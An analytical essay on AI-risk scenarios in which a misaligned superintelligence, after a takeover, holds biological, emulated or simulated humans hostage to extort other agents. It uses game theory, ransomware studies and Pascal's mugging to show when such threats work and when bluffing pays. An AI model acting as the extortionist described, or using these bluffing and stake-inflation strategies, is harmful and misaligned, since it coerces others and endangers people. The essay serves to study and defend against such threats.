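# Verifying whether hostages held by an opaque superintelligence exist and are being harmed

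## What would have to be verified?

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence (AI) that far outperforms humans at almost every kind of thinking, and it is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Writers on AI risk have suggested that a misaligned superintelligence might take hostages. It would tell another powerful agent, the counterparty, that it is holding humans and will hurt them unless the counterparty does what it asks. The counterparty might be a government that survived the AI's seizure of power, a rival AI or another civilisation. Before deciding whether to comply, it has to decide how much of the message to believe.

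Checking is hard because outsiders cannot reliably inspect the AI's reasoning, code or hardware. Part of the difficulty is technical, since present AI systems are mostly neural networks, which consist of billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand and that even their developers can interpret only in part. A hostile AI would also have reasons to hide things. After a takeover it would own the buildings, cameras and cables, so nearly everything outsiders learned about the hostages would come through its equipment. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an analysis from a website about risks of large-scale suffering, describes a one-sided case in which the AI predicts human behaviour perfectly while humans cannot see into it at all.

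Hostages give the AI leverage only if the outside counterparty cares about humans and can give the AI something it wants, such as territory, computing power or a promise not to interfere. An AI that is unable to reach such a counterparty can still hurt it by hurting humans, and may do so even if it hates no one.

### Where the idea comes from

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that an AI might threaten to mistreat conscious simulations of people in order to blackmail agents outside it. He mentions this in a single sentence, without developing it, while discussing what he calls mind crime, which is harm that an AI does to minds inside its own computations. His main example of mind crime is an AI that simulates people in enough detail for them to be conscious, studies them, and then deletes them. *Superintelligence 12*, Katja Grace's guide to the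 chapter for an online reading group, has the one-word entry "Blackmail" in a list of reasons for simulating people, and refers readers who want more to Adam Elga, another philosopher.

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), written for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt estimates how many people alive today would die if misaligned AIs took over. He guesses about half in expectation, with a 25% chance of extinction. He attributes most of this to the takeover itself and the industrial expansion that would follow, and a smaller part to AIs that actively want to kill people or do something equivalent to them. He sees two ways an AI might come to want this. Training might give it strange preferences about humans, since humans are so prominent in its training data. Or it might have dealings with distant agents, including aliens and agents it cannot communicate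 with and whose behaviour it can only predict. As part of these dealings, the AI might harm humans to carry out its own threat, or one that another system compensates it for carrying out. Greenblatt thinks the outcome for those victims would probably be worse than death.

He calls active motives to kill "pretty unlikely, but not impossible". He estimates that, given a takeover, they contribute perhaps an 8% chance of many deaths and a 4% chance of extinction. Those figures cover strange preferences and threats together, and he gives no number for threats alone.

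The comments under the forum copy of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* contain a further doubt. Some readers had suggested that outsiders might pay the AI for all sorts of things to happen to humanity, and Greenblatt replied that it would be rather surprising if the highest bidder wanted something close to as bad as killing people. That seems a fair point about buyers who want humans harmed, but it has less force against extortion, because an extortionist doesn't need to want the harm, only to find somebody who would pay to prevent it. Greenblatt thinks such parties are fairly likely to exist. He estimates a 75% or so chance that trade would give AIs a reason to spend a sliver of their resources on keeping humans alive, provided that the AIs care about such trade and nobody pays more for a different outcome.

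His definition of takeover also narrows the list of possible counterparties. Under it, AIs hold effectively all the power of civilisations that began on Earth. If a human government still has anything worth extorting, the takeover is unfinished. Once it is finished, the counterparty would have to be another AI or come from outside Earth.

All of this is very speculative, and Greenblatt describes his notes as low-effort. The scenario requires a superintelligence, a seizure of power, humans or human-like minds that the AI has kept or made, an outsider who cares about them, and an AI that sees a threat as its best move. Nobody appears to have estimated the probability that all of these conditions hold. Some research covers threats between advanced agents in general, but no study seems to address how a counterparty could verify a threat of this kind. The answer has to draw on game theory, cryptography,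 research on consciousness and cases of human kidnapping.

### Three kinds of hostage

The familiar case is captive biological humans, who were alive when the AI took power or descend from people who were. Keeping them alive would take few of the AI's resources. Greenblatt estimates that keeping physical humans alive through an AI's industrial expansion would use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach.

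An emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom describes how one could be made by scanning the brain at the level of neurons or below, then running the same algorithmic structures on a computer in a way that preserves memory and personality. Keeping emulations may take even fewer resources, something like a trillionth of the AI's total on Greenblatt's rough figure. A commenter on the forum copy argued that emulations also keep an AI's options open, since it could trade them to the widest range of beings. By the same reasoning, it could use them to threaten the widest range of beings.

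The AI could also create simulated people who never lived outside a computer. Arbital's *Mindcrime*, an encyclopedia-style article on the problem Bostrom named, stresses that a model of a human can be a person without being the person it models. It adds that such people could outnumber living humans, because an AI might run many models of each one. Greenblatt leaves simulated people of this kind out of his estimates.

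The border between an emulation and a newly created person is not sharp. Suppose an AI has letters, recordings and medical records of a woman who died before anyone could scan her brain. It could build a mind that fits all the records and fill the gaps with guesses. If asked its name, this mind would give the woman's name, and it would not be lying. Eliezer Yudkowsky writes in *Nonperson Predicates* that a highly detailed model of him might not be him, but it would still say it was Eliezer Yudkowsky and that it seemed to have experiences, for much the same reason that he would.

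### Threats, bluffs and cheap talk

A threat is an announcement that one party will do harm unless another meets a demand. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example in which Alice and Bob own $10,000 each. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her $500 to press, and she says she will press it unless he sends her $1,000.

If Bob is sure Alice will press the button, paying is cheaper for him in this one encounter. But once he has refused, pressing it would cost her $500 and gain her nothing, so he may reasonably suspect that she won't. Her threat is credible if he has reason to believe she will carry it out after a refusal. A reputation for ruthlessness might give him such a reason, if she expects to threaten other people later. So might a commitment, an arrangement that binds her to a future action even if she would later prefer another. For example, she could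 connect the button to a timer that presses it at noon unless the $1,000 has arrived. She might also carry out part of the threat to show that she is serious. According to the same analysis, commitment is hard to demonstrate when the harm would come long after the dispute is over, which could matter for an AI that threatens centuries of mistreatment.

Alice may also be bluffing and have no button, but Bob would hear the same words. Her announcement is cheap talk, a message that any sender could send without giving anything up. An AI's message "I have ten thousand people here" is also cheap talk. From here on, a holder is an AI that has hostages, and a bluffer is an AI that claims to have hostages but has none. A holder can still be insincere about its intentions, because it may have no plan to hurt the people it holds.

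Extortion resembles trade in its payoffs, since the two parties are bargaining over a payment that leaves both better off than if the threat were carried out. *Factors of extortion scenarios* distinguishes them by the default, which is roughly what the threatener would have done if it had simply pursued its own goals. In a hostage case, suppose an AI demands payment to build its factories around a human settlement instead of destroying it. If the AI was going to destroy the settlement to make room for the factories, the demand is closer to trade. If it had no use for the land, the demand is extortion. The two messages could be identical, so a counterparty that cannot see into the AI has no direct way of telling which one it has received.

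### Six claims in one message

"I have these people and I will hurt them unless you comply" sounds like one statement. None of the works above takes it apart, but at least six claims follow from it, each of which could be false while others are true:

1. Existence: the hostages exist.
2. Identity: they are who the AI says they are.
3. Capacity to suffer: there is somebody there whom bad treatment would hurt.
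4. Present condition: they are now in the state the AI describes.
5. Harm on refusal: the AI will hurt them if the counterparty refuses.
6. Sparing on compliance: the AI will not hurt them if the counterparty complies.

Verifying one of these claims can leave the others open. Suppose a rival AI sends a probe past a sealed habitat in orbit, and the probe establishes beyond doubt that ten thousand living humans are inside. This settles whether the captives exist and, for anyone who accepts that other humans can suffer, whether they can suffer. The AI holding them has also said that they are the former inhabitants of a certain town and that they are in pain, but the probe has confirmed neither. Even a complete file on every person in the habitat would not reveal what the AI plans to do. It might keep the captives unharmed after a refusal so that it can still threaten them when it makes its next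 demand, or it might get what it demanded and hurt them anyway.

The AI might also prove that it has irrevocably committed to running a certain program if the counterparty refuses, but nobody would suffer unless that program amounted to a mind capable of suffering. *Sims and Vulnerability*, a paper on the ethics of creating simulated people, quotes an argument for taking that possibility seriously: brain cells obey the laws of physics, mathematics can describe them to any degree of precision, and computers can solve the equations, so we have to consider that a simulated brain might be conscious. That argument is far from proving that any particular program is conscious, and Arbital lists uncertainty about which programs are conscious among the basic difficulties of the subject.

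Which claims are troublesome depends on the kind of hostage. The comparison below is an inference from the definitions, and its entries are rough.

| Claim | Captive biological humans | Emulations | Newly created simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Requires evidence of living bodies | Requires evidence that a particular program is running | Requires evidence that a particular program is running |
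| Identity | Bodies and memories can match older records | Memories can match, but so can those of a good imitation | No earlier person to match, only the AI's description |
| Capacity to suffer | Hardly in doubt | In dispute | In dispute, and the design may differ from a human brain |
| Present condition | Injury and illness leave physical signs | Depends on the internal state of a program | Depends on the internal state of a program |
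| Harm on refusal | Depends on the AI's future conduct | Depends on the AI's future conduct | Depends on the AI's future conduct |
| Sparing on compliance | The AI can hand the captives over | The AI can hand over one copy and keep others | The AI can hand over one copy and keep others |

Doubts about separate claims also accumulate. The probability that all six are true is the probability of existence, times the probability of identity given existence, and so on down the list. To use invented figures, if the counterparty gives each claim a 90% chance assuming the earlier ones are true, the whole message has a probability of 0.9⁶, or about 53%. At 70% each, the result is about 12%. But a counterparty may not need all six. One that cares about humans in general might not care which ones the AI holds, and could drop identity from the list. It might care about the hostages' present condition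 mainly as a clue to what the AI is willing to do later.

The claims that the AI will harm the hostages if the counterparty refuses and spare them if it complies are harder to drop, because together they determine whether the counterparty's answer makes any difference to the hostages. Complying does not help them if the AI will mistreat them anyway, or if it was never going to mistreat them. How much difference the answer must make before complying is worth considering depends on what the AI demands and what is at stake. Even unrestricted access to the hostages would not directly reveal this difference, because it depends on what the AI will do after the counterparty answers.

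## How much force does a threat lose when it cannot be checked?

A counterparty can have reason to give in without being sure that the hostages are real, as long as it thinks them likely enough that refusing would be worse. How likely they are depends partly on who else could have sent the same message. Economists and criminologists have studied similar problems in protection rackets and ransomware, where victims often can't tell whether the person threatening them could follow through. All the numbers in the hostage examples below are invented.

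### The payment rule

Call the hostages real if they exist and can suffer, and let *p* be the probability that the counterparty gives to this after hearing the AI's claim. If the counterparty refuses, it expects to lose *p* × *a* × *H*, where *a* is the chance that the AI then hurts real hostages and *H* is how bad the counterparty considers that harm to be. If it pays, it loses the demand, *D*, and bears a further cost, *F*, for inviting later threats. There is also some chance, *b*, that the AI takes the payment and hurts the hostages anyway, which adds an expected loss of *p* × *b* × *H*. Paying is cheaper than refusing if

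*p* × (*a* − *b*) × *H* > *D* + *F*

Suppose the harm is a loss of 100, meeting the demand is a loss of 10, and there will be no later threats. If the hostages are real, the chance of harm is 0.8 after a refusal and 0.1 after compliance. Let *p* be the probability that they are real. The expected loss is then 80*p* from refusing and 10 + 10*p* from complying. These are equal when *p* is 1/7, or about 14%, so the counterparty should comply if it thinks *p* is higher than that.

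*The Extortion Relationship* (2016), a simulation study of protection rackets, uses a simpler version of the rule. A shopkeeper pays if the probability of punishment times the damage is at least as large as the demand. This rule leaves out the chance that the racketeer burns the shop down even after being paid, and the cost of others learning that the shopkeeper pays. Both can matter a great deal with an opaque AI. If the chance of harm after payment were 0.7 instead of 0.1, paying would reduce the risk by only 0.1, and even a counterparty certain that the hostages were real would gain nothing by paying. If the chance stays at 0.1 but the cost of inviting later threats is 10, the threshold for paying doubles to 2 in 7, and if that cost is 60, the threshold reaches certainty.

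*Factors of extortion scenarios* warns that giving in may do much more harm than the loss of the sum demanded, because it encourages others to make threats. The warning seems to apply even more strongly to claims nobody can check, although this is an inference. Giving in to an unproven claim encourages anyone who can send a message, rather than just the AIs that can take hostages.

By the same rule, if there are no later threats, the largest demand worth meeting in this example is 70*p*, so the threat loses force in proportion to the counterparty's doubt. The limit is 70 if the counterparty is certain the hostages are real, 35 if it thinks the chance is 50%, and 3.5 if it thinks the chance is 5%. If the claimed harm is enormous, even a tiny probability can justify meeting a large demand, which is a separate problem.

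### When most claimants would be bluffing

So far we have taken *p* as given. But the counterparty forms it after receiving the message, so it should consider which AIs would have sent one. Suppose 1,000 AIs could make the claim, of which 50 hold hostages and 950 could only bluff. The demand stays at 10. Making the claim lowers the sender's payoff by 1 whether or not it is true, perhaps because the counterparty will be less willing to trade with it afterwards. Assume for now that carrying out the threat does not lower a holder's payoff.

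If all 1,000 make the claim, only 5% of the claims are true, which is below the threshold, so the counterparty refuses to pay. Each bluffer has spent 1 for nothing and would have done better to keep quiet. But if every bluffer keeps quiet, every claim is true and the counterparty pays, so a bluffer could profit by 9 by making the claim. Neither arrangement is an equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no party would gain by changing only its own.

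There is an equilibrium in between, with some bluffers making the claim and the counterparty paying some of the time. The counterparty will only sometimes pay if paying and refusing cost it the same, which means its belief must sit exactly at 1/7. If *x* is the share of bluffers who make the claim, and all holders make it, then

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95*x*) = 1/7

0.35 = 0.05 + 0.95*x*

*x* = 0.30 / 0.95 ≈ 0.32

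So about 32% of those without hostages claim to have them. Only some of them bluff, so bluffing must earn nothing on average. If *y* is the chance of payment, that means 10*y* − 1 = 0, and the counterparty pays 10% of the time.

Of the 1,000 AIs, all 50 holders and 300 of the 950 bluffers make the claim, and the counterparty pays 35 of these 350 claimants. A holder that could prove its claim would collect the full demand of 10. Without proof it can expect to collect 1, so it loses nine-tenths of its revenue. It would lose the rest if claims were free, because any chance of payment would lead all 950 bluffers to make the claim, and the counterparty would stop paying. The payment rate in this equilibrium is the cost of a claim divided by the demand, so if claims cost 5 instead of 1, the counterparty would pay half of the claimants instead of a tenth.

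Smith and Varese, in *The role of information and reputation in the Mafia*, describe much the same behaviour in protection rackets. Shopkeepers pay because they fear the Mafia, and their willingness to pay attracts "fakers", criminals who borrow the Mafia's reputation without its capacity for violence. The shopkeepers respond by refusing some of the time to filter out the fakers. They inevitably refuse some real mafiosi too, who punish them to restore the Mafia's reputation, and the renewed fear attracts fakers again. The model is theoretical, and protection rackets differ from hostage-taking in many ways, but the resemblance suggests that partial payment is not just an artefact of the invented numbers.

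### Why holders might drop out

The equilibrium above is fragile. Holders and bluffers both expect a net gain of exactly zero from speaking, yet all the holders speak and only a third of the bluffers do. If speaking were even slightly worse for holders, the equilibrium would break down.

Hurting hostages could use resources, destroy something the AI could have sold or provoke retaliation. Call this loss *c*. When the counterparty pays 10% of the time, a holder ends up hurting its hostages with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.73. It therefore expects to lose 0.73*c* by making the claim, while a bluffer, which has nobody to hurt, still expects zero. Holders do better to stay silent, and once they do, every claim comes from a bluffer and the counterparty stops paying.

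If the counterparty paid more often, holders would resume making the claim only briefly. At any payment rate above 10%, all 950 bluffers would make it too, so at most 5% of the claims would be true and the counterparty would refuse again. With the demand fixed at 10, the only stable outcome is that the counterparty never pays and no AI makes the claim. If an AI did make it, the counterparty would have reason to suspect a bluff, since bluffers have more to gain from trying.

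A holder could avoid the cost by not hurting anyone after a refusal, but a counterparty that expects this has no reason to pay.

Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) describes a similar collapse in the market for used cars. In its example, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values the same car at one and a half times its quality, so every car should sell. But only the owners know which cars are good. At a price of 1, they offer cars with a quality between 0 and 1, which average 0.5 and are worth an average of 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody buys. Lowering the price doesn't help, because the owners of the better cars withdraw them and the average quality falls in proportion, so no cars sell at any price.

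The holder is like the owner of a good car, because it has more to lose from taking part than its dishonest competitors do. But the collapse of Akerlof's market hurts buyers and honest sellers, whereas a counterparty would welcome the end of a market for threats. A good car is also worth the same to its owner whatever the buyers do, while the amount a holder loses depends on how often the counterparty refuses. Refusals force holders to carry out threats, so they lose more by holding real hostages and leave the market faster.

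Counterthreats can strengthen this effect. In a variant of the example with Alice's button, *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives Bob a button that destroys $2,000 of her money. If he is sure to press it whenever she presses hers, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500 instead of $500. In the hostage case, a promise to retaliate against any AI that hurts its hostages would affect only AIs that actually hold hostages. It would deter them, but it would also raise the proportion of bluffers among the AIs still making claims.

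Suppose lying is harder than telling the truth, so that a true claim is free but a false one lowers the bluffer's payoff by 1, perhaps because the bluffer has to invent supporting details. Holders then expect to earn 1 − 0.73*c* from speaking, and they keep speaking as long as *c* is below about 1.37. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places such situations on a continuum between cheap talk, where lying is free, and verifiable disclosure, where a sender can withhold the truth but not lie. The hostage threat collapses near the cheap-talk end, and the outcome depends on whether lying lowers a bluffer's payoff more than sincerity lowers a holder's.

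### When bluffing pays

If holders are common enough, however, the counterparty pays every claim. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 AIs are holders. Even if all 1,000 make the claim, the counterparty puts the chance that a claim is true at 30%, well above 1 in 7. It would lose an average of 24 per claim by refusing and 13 by paying, so it pays. Each bluffer profits by 9 and has no reason to stop.

If the counterparty could check the claims, it would pay the 300 holders and ignore everyone else. Because it cannot, it makes 1,000 payments, 700 of them for hostages that do not exist. Holders lose nothing from the lack of proof, at least while the demand stays at 10. How much they would lose by carrying out a threat also matters little, because the counterparty never refuses. There is also an equilibrium in which the counterparty treats every claim as a bluff and the AIs stay silent, so the payoffs alone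 do not determine which equilibrium would occur.

Bluffing can also be profitable when holders are rare, if the AIs are free to ask for less. If all 1,000 AIs in the earlier case with 50 holders demand 3.4 instead of 10, the counterparty loses an average of 4 per claim by refusing and 3.9 by paying, so it pays. A bluffer earns 2.4. A holder earns slightly less because there is a one in ten chance that it hurts its hostages anyway, but it stays in unless it would lose more than 24 by carrying out the threat. A lower price drives the good cars out of Akerlof's market, but a lower demand here gets the holder paid, so it avoids most of the expected loss from carrying out its threat. The collapse described above therefore depends on the AIs being unable or unwilling to reduce their demand.

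The number of claimants could also rise above 1,000. If 50 of *n* claimants hold hostages, the counterparty would pay each claimant at most 3,500/*n*. More bluffers would lower this maximum until, at 3,500 claimants, it equalled the cost of making a claim. The counterparty would then be paying 1 to each claimant, although only 50 of them would have hostages.

Ransomware offers some evidence of how people respond to threats they cannot check. Criminals who encrypt a company's files often say they have also copied them and will publish them unless the company pays. Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2023), in *Deception in Double Extortion Ransomware Attacks*, studied 452 attacks known to the Dutch police or an incident response firm. In about half of them, the researchers could not establish, even with hindsight, whether the attackers had taken any data. They also built a game-theoretic model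 with roughly realistic parameters. The outcome they considered most likely was that criminals claim to have data whether or not they do, and victims pay.

In their model, with the values they chose, a victim would pay up to about 20 if it knew that the criminals had its data and 10 if it knew that they didn't. A victim that can't tell, and gives theft a 60% chance, will pay up to 16. The uncertainty therefore lowers the most that criminals who have the data can get by 4, and raises it by 6 for those who are bluffing. In one of their examples, making false evidence of theft more expensive raised the criminals' expected earnings, because victims could then believe the evidence they received.

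The comparison with hostages is limited because a ransomware victim may also pay to unlock its files. An AI with only a story about hostages has no equivalent leverage. The cases that Meurs and colleagues describe in detail are not a representative sample, but they also suggest that an unsupported claim has little effect when nothing else is at stake. In four of them, the criminals said they had copied data but offered no evidence, and none of the victims believed them. Two paid anyway because their backups were inadequate. Meurs, Cartwright and Cartwright (2023), in *Double-sided Information Asymmetry in Double Extortion Ransomware*, point out that this doubt also affects criminals who are telling the truth, since their claims can look like empty threats.

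### What talk alone can convey

Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that cheap talk can convey information even when the sender's interests differ from the receiver's, but only by placing the truth within a range. The closer their interests, the more informative the messages can be.

In a simple model, a neutral observer knows how badly an AI is treating its hostages, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The counterparty wants to match its rescue effort to the truth, and the observer would like it to do slightly more, by 0.1. The observer cannot credibly report an exact figure, because if the counterparty believed exact figures, the observer would add 0.1 to them. It can credibly say whether the truth lies above or below 0.3. The counterparty responds to "below" with an effort of 0.15 and to "above" with 0.65, the midpoints of the two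 ranges. If the truth is exactly 0.3, the observer would like an effort of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to lie on either side of the line. This result follows from a formula in *Lecture 4* of an MIT game theory course (Wolitzky, 2024). By the same formula, the observer cannot credibly report anything about the hostages' treatment once it wants an extra 0.25 or more.

An AI that demands payment is a much worse source than this observer, because it wants the money whether or not it has hostages. Wolitzky lists cases in which messages convey nothing if the sender loses nothing by sending them, and one is when the sender always prefers the same one of the receiver's two possible actions. In the example with 50 holders, the claim raised the counterparty's belief from 5% to 14% only because the speaker lost something by making it.

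Comparisons are a partial exception. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods and a buyer who wants at most one. The seller doesn't care which one it sells, so it can credibly say which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. By analogy, an AI that offered to release one of two groups of captives might credibly say which group was in more danger. That could help a counterparty that already believed both groups existed, but a bluffer could make the same comparison between two invented groups. Wolitzky also doubts that such equilibria are robust, since a slight preference for selling one of the goods could decide what the seller says.

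### When is extortion worth attempting?

*Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, a companion piece to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, approaches the question through the size of the payoffs. It proposes that extortion works well only if three ratios are favourable:

- The threatener's gain if the victim pays, divided by its loss if it carries out the threat, should be above 1.
- The victim's loss from paying, divided by the additional loss if it refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, should be below 1.
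- The harm to the victim, divided by the cost to the threatener of causing it, should be above 1.

For Alice's threat to Bob, the ratios are 2 ($1,000 against $500), about 0.11 ($1,000 against $9,000) and 20 ($10,000 against $500), all in her favour. The first ratio would fall below 1 if Bob could retaliate strongly enough. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* uses this to explain why nuclear powers did not demand money from each other during the Cold War.

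The hostage example has the same ratios if carrying out the threat costs the AI 5. But with 50 holders among 1,000 AIs and a fixed demand of 10, the threat fails, because a cost of 5 is more than enough to make the holders drop out. So favourable ratios are not sufficient when the victim can't check the claim. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* does not claim that they are, and it lists credibility among its open questions.

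Algebra gives part of the answer. If Alice always presses the button after a refusal and never after payment, she comes out ahead as long as Bob pays more than a third of the time. In general, the payment rate has to exceed 1/(1 + the first ratio). Bob should pay if he thinks there is more than a 10% chance that refusing will cost him his money. In general, that chance has to exceed the second ratio/(1 + the second ratio). When either ratio is exactly 1, its threshold is 50%. At the proposed limits, therefore, a threat would still be worth making if it worked only half the time, and worth giving in to if the victim thought there was only a 50% chance it was genuine.

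An opaque AI's threat may have to work despite much more doubt than that. If the counterparty gives in only 10% of the time, the first ratio has to be above 9, so the AI must lose less than a ninth of the value of what it demands when it carries out the threat. An AI with abundant resources might well meet this condition if it can hurt the hostages with little effort and does not fear retaliation.

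### What a single encounter leaves out

Each example so far has one message and one answer. *The Extortion Relationship* reports that when Smith and Varese let the same criminal and shopkeeper meet twice, the number of equilibria rose from three to six. In one, even fakers punish a refusal, because punishing makes them look like the Mafia. A bluffer has no hostages to harm, but one that can create simulated people could become a holder if it expected to make further demands. The share of holders, which the earlier examples fixed at 5% or 30%, would then depend on what the counterparty was expected to do.

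Reputation can also keep threats working long after the last act of violence. In the simulation behind *The Extortion Relationship*, a shopkeeper who has just been punished puts the chance of further punishment at 1, then divides that estimate by 1.1 at every step without another attack. The demand is 100 and the expected damage is 1,000,000, so he keeps paying until the estimate falls below 1 in 10,000, which takes 97 steps. When shopkeepers also learn from what happens to their neighbours, the racket needs far fewer punishments. But neighbours can see a burnt shop, whereas an opaque AI's announcement that it has hurt hostages because somebody else refused its demands is one more claim to verify, and it may not frighten anyone who doubted the first one.

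In the model, the AI also has no special ability to predict the counterparty, which is a strange assumption about a superintelligence. The counterparty can pay 10% of the time only if the AI cannot tell in advance which 10%. An AI that could tell would make its claim only on those occasions. Whether a counterparty could protect itself with a policy of never paying depends more on its ability to commit to that policy than on evidence.

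Perhaps the most serious problem is the assumption that both sides know how many holders there are. Meurs and colleagues call such shared knowledge a strong assumption even for ransomware, where the police have hundreds of cases on file. No one has comparable records for superintelligences that take hostages. With the threshold at 1 in 7, a counterparty that put the share of holders at 10% would refuse most demands of 10, while one that put it at 20% could pay every AI that asked.

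## Can very large claimed stakes make up for missing proof?

An AI that threatens simulated people can claim to have any number of them, and a larger number costs nothing extra to say. Suppose that the harm of 100 in the earlier example came from ten thousand hostages, and that the AI now claims ten million. If harm grows in proportion, 100,000 is at stake. With the demand still at 10 and no later threats, the counterparty should now pay if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 7,000 chance that the hostages are real, whereas the threshold used to be 1 in 7. It could be almost certain that the AI was bluffing and still have reason to pay. (The figures in the hostage examples are again invented.)

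### Pascal's mugging

Philosophers call an extreme form of this problem Pascal's mugging. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a stranger who threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people unless he is given five dollars. The arrows stand for repeated exponentiation, so 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with that many 3s, and 3^^^^3 is unimaginably larger still.

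The stranger is almost certainly lying, but it is hard to justify a probability small enough to offset the claimed stakes. On a standard formal approach, each extra bit needed to describe a hypothesis halves its probability. Magic powers take many bits to describe, so the threat starts out very improbable. Specifying the number 3^^^^3 adds only a few more bits, because a short program can compute it. Yudkowsky suggests a probability written as a decimal point, enough zeros to fill the Bible, and then a 1. Multiplying 3^^^^3 by that probability leaves a number that is still, for practical purposes, 3^^^^3. An AI that simply followed the arithmetic would let such threats override all its other goals. Yudkowsky would not pay, but he could not say which rule justified his refusal.

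*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) replaces the threat with an offer. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks for Pascal's wallet today and promises him a reward tomorrow. Pascal values the wallet's contents at one happy day, and thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his word. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal can therefore expect to receive 100 happy days in exchange for one, so he hands over his wallet.

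In a later essay, *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky objects that Bostrom's number is too small to cause the real difficulty, since he would give a random stranger less than a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of having such powers. He also thinks that ordinary hypotheses about the physical universe, with its roughly 10⁸⁰ visible atoms, should not cause the difficulty. A hostage-taking AI would be part of that universe. Its claims would involve far smaller numbers than the stranger's but would be far more believable, so a reply that works against the stranger may not work against the AI.

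### Should belief fall as the number rises?

Pascal briefly defends himself by giving the mugger a 1 in 1,000 chance of returning with 100 livres, but a much lower chance of returning with 20,000. Baumann (2009) points out in *Counting on numbers* that the mugger never objects to this. If the probability Pascal assigns falls at least as fast as the promised sum rises, the mugger gains nothing by promising more.

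Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue the dialogue to test the defence. Their Pascal sets the probability of receiving *x* days of bliss at 1 / (10⁶ × (*x* + 1,000)), so no promise has an expected value above a millionth of a day of bliss. The mugger replies that 2ˣ of his colleagues are silently promising the same reward, which makes the expected gain infinite. Pascal can escape by choosing a formula that makes the probability fall even faster, but the mugger points out that his only reason for choosing it is to keep his wallet.

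The hostage case does give an independent reason to doubt larger claims more, because a bluffer can name any figure but few AIs could really hold ten million people. Suppose that, in the earlier population of 1,000 AIs with 50 holders, one holder has ten million hostages and the other 49 have ten thousand each. If all 1,000 claim ten million, only one claim in a thousand is accurate, but that is still above the threshold of 1 in 7,000. Counting the smaller groups of hostages as well, the counterparty should be willing to pay each claimant up to about 73, compared with 3.5 when every holder had ten thousand. The payment rises because doubt has grown by less than the stakes have. Doubt would keep pace only if AIs with a thousand times as many hostages were a thousand times rarer, and nobody knows whether they would be.

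Even a superintelligence that really holds hostages has reason to exaggerate the stakes. A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* suggests that a mugger who really could kill vast numbers of people would do better to overstate his power by a factor of 10 or 100 and ask for $10 instead of $5.

The demand can also count against the claim. Hiller and Hasan argue that anyone with the mugger's supposed powers would have little need for a wallet, so asking for one is evidence that he lacks those powers. Similarly, if an AI says it is running ten million people and demands a small data centre, the counterparty might wonder why it doesn't use the computers it already has. The argument is weaker if the AI wants something it cannot produce itself, such as a promise not to interfere.

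### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a more principled reason for doubt, which Yudkowsky develops in *Pascal's Muggle*. Only a handful of people can ever have decisive control over the fate of the same *X* people, so someone picked at random from everyone who ever exists has very roughly a 1 in *X* chance of having that control. Before you look at any evidence, the more people supposedly depend on your decision, the less likely it is that they do. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty.

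The penalty can be so large that it leads someone to reject strong evidence. In Yudkowsky's story, the mugger answers a sceptic by tearing open the sky and displaying himself at the controls of the universe. The sceptic still refuses to believe that a googolplex of lives (10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰) depends on his five dollars, because no evidence that a human brain could take in would overcome the penalty. Days later he has to reject a colleague's well-supported theory of dark energy, because it implies that humanity could one day create a googolplex of people.

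For numbers that fit inside the known universe, the penalty is severe, but evidence can overcome it. The strength of evidence is its likelihood ratio, or how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. With a penalty of 1 in ten million, a ratio of about ten million brings the odds back to even. That is not an extraordinary amount of evidence, since any particular sequence of 23 fair coin tosses is about that improbable.

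Yudkowsky later noticed that someone who accepts the penalty can still respond to evidence before being convinced. If *X* lives are claimed to be at stake and the prior probability is 1/*X*, evidence with a likelihood ratio of a billion raises the probability to about a billion/*X*. Multiplying by *X* gives an expected billion lives, so under this penalty the claimed number cancels out and only the quality of the evidence matters. A bluffer would be about as likely to send an unsupported message as an AI that really held hostages, so the message has a ratio near 1, and the expected number of lives at stake is about one whether the AI says ten thousand or ten million.

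Such a penalty would be very convenient for a counterparty, but the reasoning behind it isn't secure. Yudkowsky finds it a bit suspicious and says that, if he saw the sky open, he would rethink his prior probabilities instead of mechanically updating them. He regards a penalty of this kind as the best available way to stop remote possibilities from dominating every decision, but calls the problem wide open. In the hostage case, a counterparty that already knows it faces a superintelligence also knows that it is in a very unusual position. That knowledge could offset much of the penalty before the AI mentions hostages, although how much is unclear.

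### Limiting the harm or ignoring small chances

Bostrom's Pascal says his utility function is unbounded, meaning there is no limit to how good or bad an outcome can be for him. A counterparty with a limit would be harder to mug. If it treated no harm as worse than 1,000, the threshold for meeting a demand of 10 would never fall below 1 in 70, whatever the AI claimed. But in the example, the harm reaches 1,000 at 100,000 hostages. If an AI really held that many and then created ten million more, the counterparty would not consider the situation any worse. A higher limit would reduce this indifference but make large claims effective again.

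A milder version of this idea applies to identical copies. If the AI runs the same simulated person a million times with exactly the same experiences, it is debatable whether that is a million times as bad as doing it once. A counterparty that thought it wasn't could discount claims about duplicates and still care about large numbers of different people.

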